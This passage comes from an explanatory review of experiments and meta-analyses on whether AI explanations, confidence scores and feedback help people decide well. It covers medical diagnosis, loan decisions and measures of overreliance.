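Physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Their accuracy gains were 25.8% with the prediction alone and 17.7% with written explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore gives no sign that the explanations improved accuracy more than the prediction alone, and it doesn't establish that they reduced it. Zewe nevertheless reports that physicians did best with the prediction alone, and TechFeed describes the explanations as harmful to them.

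The explanations did help physicians' confidence better match whether they were right. This could be valuable even if their first diagnosis is no better, because a doctor who realises she is unsure can order a test or refer the patient to a dermatologist. The experiment did not measure these next steps.

Physicians probably knew enough to check an explanation against the image and notice when the explanation was wrong. But expertise may not account for the whole difference, because the two groups did different tasks. The physicians chose among four diseases, while the other group only had to tell melanoma from moles. A better test of expertise would give both groups the same images and advice.

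### Showing steps, doubts and sources

Many systems now let users read a model's reasoning step by step. This could help people catch mistakes, but the extra text can also persuade them. The 2025 hiring experiment that showed some participants an AI's reasoning concluded, in the words of its title, that this "increases trust but crowds out unique human knowledge".

How a system lays out the steps may matter too. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, a small study from September 2026, compared six formats. An AI-generated article, Pipeline Mag's *The AI Plan You Approve Is the One You Check Least* (2026), reports that the most popular format broke the problem into a plan. People who saw a plan wrongly flagged 19.2% of correct answers as mistakes, compared with 7.7% for people who saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

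The false-alarm figures suggest that plans make good answers harder to recognise. The article takes them as evidence that people don't check plans carefully, and warns users of the coding tool Claude Code, which shows a plan before it changes any files. But the figures reflect people rejecting correct answers, which is underreliance, so they don't show that people accept bad answers or approve plans without checking them, which would be overreliance.

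Another approach is to tell people that the model may be wrong. Marusich and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) that used logic questions from the US law school admission test. The language model's answers were equally likely to be right or wrong. People were 10% more accurate with the answers than without them, but 4% less accurate than the model alone.

Bo and colleagues tested ways to make people more careful, including a general disclaimer and highlights that marked uncertainty. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to improve appropriate reliance. Other measures could reduce overreliance but made people slower. A disclaimer is a very simple form of output-focused information, since people learn from it that the model makes mistakes but not where to expect them.

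Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), cited by Marusich and colleagues, compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence. People who saw explanations tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were.

Probabilities may make an AI's doubt clearer than prose does, but the evidence for this has weakened. In the 2026 experiment with visual puzzles, people recovered from more of the AI's errors when they saw probabilities than when they saw a language model's explanation. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the researchers first called their paper *The Persuasion Paradox* and wrote that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. In August 2026, they retitled it and reported that recovery from errors did not differ significantly between the four kinds of help (p = 0.055). They now conclude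 that no single form of support works for every task.

Results on logic questions show why a general rule is hard to find. In the same experiment, the language model's rationales made people much more accurate on these questions than the AI alone, but in Bo and colleagues' experiment, people answering questions from the same kind of test did slightly worse than their AI alone.

Citing sources could make an ordinary rationale easier to check. Marusich and colleagues mention earlier research in which citing information from experts reduced people's distrust of AI. But less distrust improves decisions only when the AI is reliable, and a citation can make a claim seem credible even if the source doesn't support it.

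## What people prefer and trust compared with how well they decide

Asking people to rate how much they like an explanation is much easier than testing their decisions. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, point out that many evaluations of explainable AI rely heavily on such ratings. The ratings would be enough if people preferred the explanations that helped them most.

### When people want an explanation

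Whether people want an explanation seems to depend on whether the AI surprised them. In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) showed people scenarios in which a program classified texts, then asked them which explanation they would want. When the output matched their expectations, most wanted none. Those who did want one preferred a factual explanation, which gives the features of the text that led to the output.

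When the output was unexpected, people varied more in which explanation they wanted. Those who answered in their own words slightly favoured a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the system's internal workings produced the output. Those who chose from a list agreed less with one another, so this preference is weak and may depend on how researchers ask the question.

If loan officers are similar, they will ask for explanations mostly when they disagree with the AI. When an officer wrongly expects the baker to default and the AI predicts the same, the officer has no reason to ask.

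*Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations* (2026), by Yuan Sun and colleagues, tested what happens when a system doesn't perform as users were told it would. The researchers invented a dating site, and 227 single people in the United States answered its questions about themselves. According to Penn State's *To explain or not*, they read that the site normally found five "Top Picks" for each user. The site then showed them two, five or ten, with a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a short one or none.

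Detailed explanations raised trust when people got more or fewer matches than promised, while short ones worked better when people got the promised five. In Penn State's slightly different account, a simple explanation was enough for people who got ten matches, and only those who got two needed a detailed one. These details are uncertain because each of the nine groups had only about 25 people. There were also no right or wrong matches, so we can't tell from the study whether the people who trusted the site more were right to do so.

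Surprise at an AI's output can be a useful warning. In the hiring experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, people trusted the algorithm less after inaccurate scores, which the researchers attributed to violated expectations. The charts did not make the wrong scores more surprising, and people who saw the charts stayed closer to those scores. An explanation shown just when something looks wrong may therefore lead people to dismiss a justified doubt.

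### Explaining why a car stopped

The kind of explanation people like may depend on whether they think of the system as having goals. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, had 54 people watch short animations of a car in traffic and write about what it did. Depending on the prompt, they explained why the car had acted as it did to reach its goal, what had influenced it, or what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. Another 382 people rated how detailed, complete and satisfying these explanations were.

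In one animation, the car turned right and stopped for pedestrians. Raters gave 4.8 out of 5 to an explanation that the car was obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe, and 2.06 to "It just followed the directions".

On average, people rated explanations by purpose and explanations by influence above counterfactual ones, by about the same small amount. Asking writers for a purpose therefore did not lead to higher ratings than asking for a cause. But most of the explanations mixed several types. Across all of them, the best predictor of a high rating was how much raters thought the text referred to the car's goals. Whether the writers believed a person or a computer was driving made no difference.

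The comparison was somewhat unfair to counterfactuals. Two of the prompts asked writers to explain the car's actions, but the counterfactual prompt asked them only to describe changes to the scene. Raters then judged every answer as an explanation of the car's actions. Gyevnar and colleagues also cite earlier experiments that found the opposite preference. In one, an app estimated whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and users were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with statements of the cause.

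The writers knew nothing about the car's software, so their explanations could earn high ratings for making sense of the animation even if they matched no real driving system. Raters also reported how much each explanation helped them judge when to trust the car, and the three types hardly differed on this measure. Nobody had to make a decision, such as whether to take over the wheel.

### Predicting the AI or making the decision

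Some researchers avoid relying on opinions by giving people a proxy task, an artificial exercise that stands in for the real decision. Usually, people predict what the AI will do. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from such a task carry over to real decisions.

Both tasks used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. For half the meals, the AI's explanation was a set of four plates it classed as similar, and for the other half it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people saw both kinds of explanation, learned how much fat each meal contained and predicted whether the AI would put it above a certain percentage. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw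 the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation.

| Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| **Decision task** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
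| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred explanations that showed similar plates when they had to predict the AI's answer, and explanations that listed ingredients when they had to make the decision themselves. The prediction task would therefore have misled a designer about which explanation users would like. Its results also didn't show that the similar plates would help people catch more of the AI's mistakes. In the apartment experiments, too, people who were better at predicting the model's price were no better at estimating the real price.

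When people made real decisions, they preferred and trusted the explanation that made them more likely to be misled by the AI's errors. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who compared the photograph with four plates of fries could see the mistake.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations, because the AI was usually right. When the AI was right, people did slightly better with the ingredients than with the similar plates, but this difference was not significant either. If that difference were real, the similar plates would produce more correct decisions only with an AI that was right less than about 83% of the time.

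People's ratings matched their accuracy when comparing explanations with no explanation, but not when comparing one kind of explanation with another. Another 19 people, who saw recommendations without explanations, trusted the AI less and found it less helpful than people who saw explanations. They were also less accurate, at 68% compared with 74%.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference between the tasks comes from effort. Predicting the AI required people to study its explanations, so they preferred the kind that took less thought. People making decisions could skip the explanations, and a demanding list of ingredients may have made the AI look competent. When the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions, eight preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, but 11 people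 are too few to be sure.

### Explanations with nothing in them

People can be satisfied even with an explanation that contains no useful information. Shymanski and colleagues tested this with 189 people who chose the best age for others to start drawing a US Social Security pension. The participants worked through ten practice cases, seeing the right answer after each one, and then did ten test cases without help for a bonus.

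A third of them got no explanations during practice. Another third got empty ones, such as a statement that filing at 70 produces the most benefits for this person. The rest got what the researchers call actionable explanations, which added information about the reasons. For example, someone who will live a long time should file later because the monthly payments will be higher. (Cabrera and colleagues used "actionable" in a narrower sense.)

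| Explanations during practice | Average error in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Empty | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Actionable | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

In the test, people who had seen actionable explanations made smaller errors than people who had seen empty ones (p = 0.0025) and earned larger bonuses. They also earned significantly larger bonuses than people who had seen no explanations (p = 0.036), but their errors were not significantly smaller (p = 0.073). People who had seen empty explanations performed about as well as those who had seen none.

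Despite this difference, people were about equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were actionable or empty, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than half a point on a seven-point scale. People did not rate the actionable explanations significantly higher for helping them understand (p = 0.091), or think the practice had prepared them significantly better, but a moderate difference was still possible on both ratings.

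People who felt that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), as did people who thought the explanations had helped them (−0.32). But they gave these ratings after the test, in which they saw their error and bonus for every case, so someone who had just done well could easily conclude that the practice had been good. Satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to performance (−0.07).

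The experiment also helps compare explanations with output-focused information, because everyone saw the right answers during practice and people who got no explanations had only this outcome feedback. The bonuses suggest that a good explanation can add something to it. But the useful sentences were about pension rules, and the researchers wrote them by hand. Like the exercise explanations, these sentences taught people the task, and they would have been just as useful in a leaflet with no AI involved.

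Empty explanations can affect trust as well as satisfaction. Shymanski and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which real and empty explanations both increased people's trust in a system that recommended healthy choices. Behaviour descriptions helped people with the woodpeckers without changing how much they said they trusted the AI, so trust ratings don't always reflect a real benefit. Outcome feedback made people rely more on the AI's predictions about second dates but didn't reliably improve their estimates.

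### Choosing not to know

People's choices about explanations, like their ratings, can be poor evidence of what is useful, even though choices have consequences. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found that people make poor choices about explanations, and used two experiments to separate two possible reasons, that people don't want to know what an explanation would reveal or that they don't realise how useful it is.

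In the main experiment in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), 2,512 people acted as loan officers for a private US lender, which used their decisions for real $10,000 loans to unemployed borrowers. In each pair of borrowers, the AI rated one as less than 10% likely to default and the other as more than 90% likely. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both.

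Some participants got a fixed bonus, while others got a bonus only if the loan was repaid. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that roughly 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. People whose pay depended on repayment were more likely than the others to ask for the scores, but less likely to ask for an explanation. When participants knew that the explanation could show whether race and gender had affected the scores, this gap was about 10 percentage points. (A summary by the research library Altiorem, also called *Preference for explainable AI*, puts it at 8.8 points.)

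People might have skipped the explanations because reading them took effort. To test this, Chan replaced race and gender for some participants with an irrelevant detail. The preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), says this detail was whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. These explanations took as much effort to read but could not reveal discrimination. With them, the gap between the two pay groups almost disappeared, so people with money at stake seem to have avoided the other explanations because of what they might learn.

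This comparison accounts for the gap between the pay groups, but not for why so many people skipped the explanations overall. Some may have thought they had little to gain from them.

### Undervaluing what would help

Chan's second experiment removed the question of fairness, so people had no moral reason to avoid an explanation. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid. The AI rated the borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation of whether the gap was the reason.

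Participants then learned, free of charge, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because they could use it to check whether the gap had caused the high score. If it had, the AI had misread a harmless fact and they could discount its warning. Otherwise, the warning still applied.

An example with invented figures shows how large the change in value can be. Suppose the AI gives half of its high scores because of employment gaps and half because of debts, and 70% of the borrowers in each half default. A loan officer who knows nothing else should predict default for every high score, and will be right 70% of the time. The explanation has no value to her, because she would make the same prediction whichever reason it gives.

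Now suppose she knows that the borrower was studying, and that only 20% of such borrowers default if their high score came from the gap. If it came from debts, 70% still default.

| What the officer knows about the student | Best prediction | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Repayment | 55% |
| The score came from the gap | Repayment | 80% |
| The score came from debts | Default | 70% |

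With the explanation, she would be right 75% of the time on average, a gain of 20 percentage points. The explanation is useful to her only because she knows about the certificate.

Chan's participants did not see this. After learning about the certificate, they offered 25.6% less for the explanation. Offers rose only when Chan explicitly guided participants through the reasoning, and then by 23.7%. Answering the question again probably doesn't explain the drop by itself, since the guided participants offered more. The guidance may have worked partly as a hint that the explanation was worth buying, but its logic was correct.

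This is a particular problem for the loan officer, because her advantage over the AI often comes from information it lacks. If she knows a good reason for the baker's short credit history, she may think she doesn't need the AI's explanation, when knowing that reason is what would make the explanation useful. People sometimes judge the value of explanations better. In the maze experiments, they gave up more of their earnings for explanations that saved them more work. But the benefit of a highlighted path is obvious, while Chan's participants had to combine two facts to see how an explanation would help.

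The participants were online workers with a dollar or less at stake in the main experiment, so professional loan officers might behave differently. They would have more experience, but also larger bonuses and more to lose from discovering that their employer's system discriminates.

### Explanations for other purposes

People use explanations to find bias, contest a refusal or learn what to do next time, as well as to make more accurate decisions. Chan's main experiment gives good evidence for using them to find bias.

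The preregistration describes three explanations. One gave only a vague account of how a neural network predicts risk. The other two added a feature attribution, which covered either financial facts alone or race and gender as well. According to Altiorem's summary, people who learned that race and gender had raised the predicted risk were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. This 40.6% relative increase implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not explain the change.

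A bank that scored these decisions only by repayment would count most of the overrides as mistakes, because the AI gave the second borrower a 90% chance of default. But the participants objected to how the AI reached its prediction, and they could do so even if they thought the prediction was accurate. An overall accuracy figure would not have given them this reason to override the AI.

When explanations are meant to help people find bias, greater trust may even be a sign that they have failed. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when given misleading explanations than when given truthful ones that revealed the bias. The misleading explanations would have scored higher on a questionnaire about trust.

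Information about an AI's outputs can also reveal bias. A bank could compare the AI's errors for different groups of borrowers and might find that it overestimates risk for women. This comparison can expose unfairness even when gender is not one of the model's inputs and so never appears on a chart. However, the chart shows what affected a particular applicant's score, which she may need to know to challenge it.

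Neither kind of information helps if nobody looks at it, and Chan's results suggest that people who profit from a biased prediction are especially likely to avoid looking. Other participants disapproved. When they could pay to reduce someone's bonus, they imposed 51% higher penalties on people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender mattered. Altiorem's summary suggests requiring explanations in some cases or giving auditors access to them, which would not depend on the loan officer choosing to look.

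The person who receives the decision may also need a different explanation from the person who makes it. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) compared preferences for explanations of targeted advertising and loan decisions. Counterfactuals were unpopular except after a bad outcome, such as a refused loan. This makes sense for the baker, who can apply for less or dispute the refusal if she learns that the bank would have approved $11,000. The same fact doesn't help the officer judge whether she would repay.

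An applicant's preference for an explanation doesn't prove that it works. To find out whether the explanation helps people contest decisions, researchers would have to compare how often wrongly refused applicants get the decision reversed with and without the explanation.

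## Pooled results and why studies disagree

Experiments on explanations have found gains in performance, losses and, most often, no clear difference. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate their average effect, giving more weight to more precise ones. Because the experiments measure performance in different ways, researchers first convert each result to a common scale. They divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person.

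### Explanations compared with no AI and with AI alone

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people made decisions that were either right or wrong, and different groups got different kinds of help. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation between results is not due to chance.

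| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Variation beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 4,589 | +0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | +0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

If accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the first effect is worth about six points and the second about one.

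In the first comparison, gains attributed to explanations may come from the prediction, as in the income task that Alufaisan and colleagues tested. In an experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people's accuracy was 37.0% when they answered alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and 48.8% after they then saw an explanation. The last figure is almost 12 points higher than the first, but accuracy did not rise when the explanation appeared.

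Only the second comparison tests explanations, and its small effect may still be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the danger that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. The average effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

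Leaving out five unusual results hardly changes the average in this comparison (0.10), but it cuts the share of variation beyond chance from 50% to 15%. Most of these experiments therefore agree fairly well that explanations add little to a prediction. In the comparison with no AI, removing the three most unusual results lowers the average to 0.40, but the share of variation beyond chance stays at 84%, probably because the AIs and tasks differed so much.

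The type of explanation did not account for the differences between studies. Feature attributions had a significant average effect (0.11), while examples (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02) did not. But the three averages did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49), so they don't show that feature attributions work best. The categories are also rough: Haag counted short rules, like those Alufaisan and colleagues tested, as counterfactuals, and had no category for rationales written by language models.

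### Combinations of people and AI

A broader meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

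The table shows how these results varied with what the AI displayed, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| What people saw | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | +0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| No explanation | +0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
| The AI's confidence | +0.59 (0.47 to 0.71) | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) |
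| No confidence score | +0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |

Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers may want to focus less on both and more on how people and AI divide the work.

These figures are weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's second comparison, because many of the results with explanations come from different experiments than the results without them, with different tasks and AIs. The intervals are also too wide to rule out an effect of 0.09. But the figures show no large benefit from explanations, and they probably would if there were one.

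In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *AutoAnalysis*, a successor to their earlier analysis that focuses on generative AI. AI agents find the papers, extract the results and update the analysis as new studies appear. The first release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The pattern was similar to before, with people using AI doing better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

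This time, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This comparison has the same flaw as Haag's first one, because the improvement includes whatever the AI's answer contributed. The apparent reversal of the 2024 result may only mean that the AIs that gave explanations were better at the task. The researchers also tested many features of the studies without correcting for the number of tests, and they call these findings exploratory.

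### A reply about feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 results are too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They went back to all 74 papers and recorded further details of each condition. People typically made 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten papers included such feedback.

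When people got explanations, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.30 if people also got feedback, and underperformed it by 0.31 if they didn't. The estimated difference between these results is large but uncertain (0.60, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people check how reliable the AI is.

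The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, because only four papers tested explanations combined with feedback. In two of them, one by Alufaisan and colleagues and one by Bansal and colleagues, adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing predictions alone. The good results in this group may therefore have another cause, such as Bansal and colleagues' choice of an AI about as accurate as the participants.

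Berger and colleagues point out that none of the 74 papers assigned feedback at random. Ahn and colleagues later assigned it at random in their experiments on second dates, and found that a chart and feedback together had no effect beyond what each had separately.

### Who is more accurate

In the 2024 meta-analysis, the benefit of combining people and AI varied most with which was more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

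Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with the experiment on behaviour descriptions, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on every task. On hotel reviews, people were right about 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. On birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To explain the pattern, the researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but they did not test this.

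Differences in accuracy can also make the same explanation look helpful in one study and harmful in another. Suppose an explanation makes people hand more decisions to the AI, without helping them choose which. Then

change in accuracy = extra share of decisions handed over × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)

Three studies could report a benefit, no effect and harm even if people responded to the explanation in exactly the same way, because the result also depends on how accurate the people and the AI are. If an explanation leads people to hand over an extra 10% of their decisions to an AI, their accuracy rises by two percentage points when the AI is right 80% of the time and they are right 60% of the time. Their accuracy doesn't change when both are right 70% of the time, and it falls by two points when the AI is right 60% of the time and they are right 80% of the time.

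### Answering before seeing the advice

Experiments also differ in whether people have to give their own answer before they see the AI's. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters. It asked 298 online participants to predict which of 15 university students would drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was correct for 11 of them. Half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately. The others answered first, then saw the prediction and could revise their answer. Within each half, some people also saw the three facts that best supported the prediction. Nobody learned the right answers until the end.

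Here the two-step procedure increased overreliance, and the odds that people accepted a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high with two steps as with one (p = 0.001). Many designers expect the procedure to reduce overreliance by making people think for themselves, and an earlier experiment had found that it did.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked on an answer were more open to the AI's answer. The result depends on only four wrong predictions, which were the same for everyone, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. The result is good evidence that the two-step procedure doesn't always protect people, but not that the procedure usually does harm.

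The procedure also changed how explanations affected trust, measured on a five-point scale.

| | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| Prediction with explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |

Trust was slightly higher with explanations under the two-step procedure and slightly lower under the one-step procedure. This reversal was statistically significant, and a team that used only one of the procedures would have missed it.

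People's behavior showed no such reversal. Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance, and the procedure did not significantly change this. The experiment therefore helps explain why studies disagree about trust, but not why they disagree about whether explanations improve decisions. The apartment experiments give some reason to think the procedure can affect decisions too, because the harm from showing the formula disappeared when people priced every apartment before seeing the model.

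Evidence on average performance comes mostly from one-step designs, while evidence on appropriate reliance comes mostly from designs with two or more steps. Berger and colleagues coded 236 of the 370 results in the 2024 meta-analysis as coming from one-step designs and 114 as coming from two-step designs. Nearly all the studies of reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used two or more steps.

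### Which measure of reliance

Studies also measure overreliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis found three approaches in the 22 studies they reviewed. Ten used the traditional view, which is based only on the AI's advice and the final decision. Another ten used the appropriateness view, which also considers the person's first answer and excludes cases where it already matched the advice. Two used the dominance view, which is based on whether the AI's influence was good or bad for the decision.

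Suppose the baker would repay her loan, so the right decision is to lend. The table shows how each view classifies four possible cases.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Lend | Refuse | Refuse | Overreliance | Incorrect reliance on the AI | Detrimental overreliance |
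| Refuse | Lend | Lend | Appropriate reliance | Correct reliance on the AI | Beneficial overreliance |
| Lend | Lend | Lend | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

In the third case, the officer corrects her mistake because of the AI. Two of the views treat this as the behaviour designers want, and the third view calls it a beneficial form of overreliance.

The choice of view can change the figures substantially. Say the AI is wrong about 20 applications. The officer makes the same mistake on 12 of them before seeing its advice and keeps her answer. She starts out right on the other eight but switches to the AI's wrong answer on two. On the traditional view, she overrelied in 14 of 20 cases, or 70%. On the appropriateness view, she did so in two of eight, or 25%. The first figure counts as overreliance 12 mistakes she had already made before seeing the advice. The second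 leaves them out, even though the advice may have stopped her from noticing them.

A measure that combines several behaviours can also obscure how an explanation affected people's behaviour. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations increased appropriate reliance, but their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice (p = 0.39). The study therefore found no evidence that explanations made people better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

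Accuracy is the most common measure in the review, used in 16 of the 22 studies, and the easiest to compare between experiments. It is also the measure most affected by whether the AI is better than the people using it. If studies reported accuracy separately for correct and wrong advice, along with any first answers people gave, readers could calculate most of the other measures.

### Separating the two kinds of information

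None of these four pooled analyses compares output-focused information with mechanism-focused explanations. Haag compared AI with explanations to AI alone, but some of the "AI alone" groups also saw the AI's confidence, which is output-focused information. The result therefore combines experiments that added an explanation to a bare prediction with experiments that added one to a prediction and its confidence.

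Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed confidence scores and explanations separately. The shortfall was 0.12 with a confidence score and 0.25 with an explanation, but this difference does not show that confidence scores work better, because the intervals overlap heavily and experiments that displayed both count towards both figures. Berger and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison by looking at feedback and explanations together, but feedback is only one form of output-focused information, and it also teaches people the task.

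To separate the two kinds, researchers would have to code each group within an experiment, not each paper as a whole. For every group, they would need to record:

- which forms of information people saw, with borderline forms such as counterfactuals in a category of their own;
- what the comparison group saw, including any accuracy figure, confidence score or practice with right answers;
- whether the information arrived before or after the decision, and whether people had already answered;
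- how accurate the people and the AI were alone;
- how often people followed correct and wrong advice.

Some of this work has been done. Berger and colleagues had two people code the feedback, practice and order of steps in every study, and a third settle disagreements. The last item is harder because it usually requires the original data for each decision, which they found few researchers share.

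Few experiments test both kinds of information, so most of the comparison would have to be indirect:

difference between the two kinds = effect of adding output-focused information to AI alone − effect of adding an explanation to AI alone

Both effects should come from experiments that assigned people to groups at random. Subtracting one effect from the other is fair only if the two sets of experiments used similar tasks, people and AIs. The difference is also imprecise because it includes the uncertainty in both effects. If researchers could estimate the effect of output-focused information as precisely as Haag estimated the effect of explanations, the difference would have a margin of error of about 0.11 standard deviations, or 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on the scale used above. Few experiments have tested behaviour descriptions, so the margin would currently be much wider.
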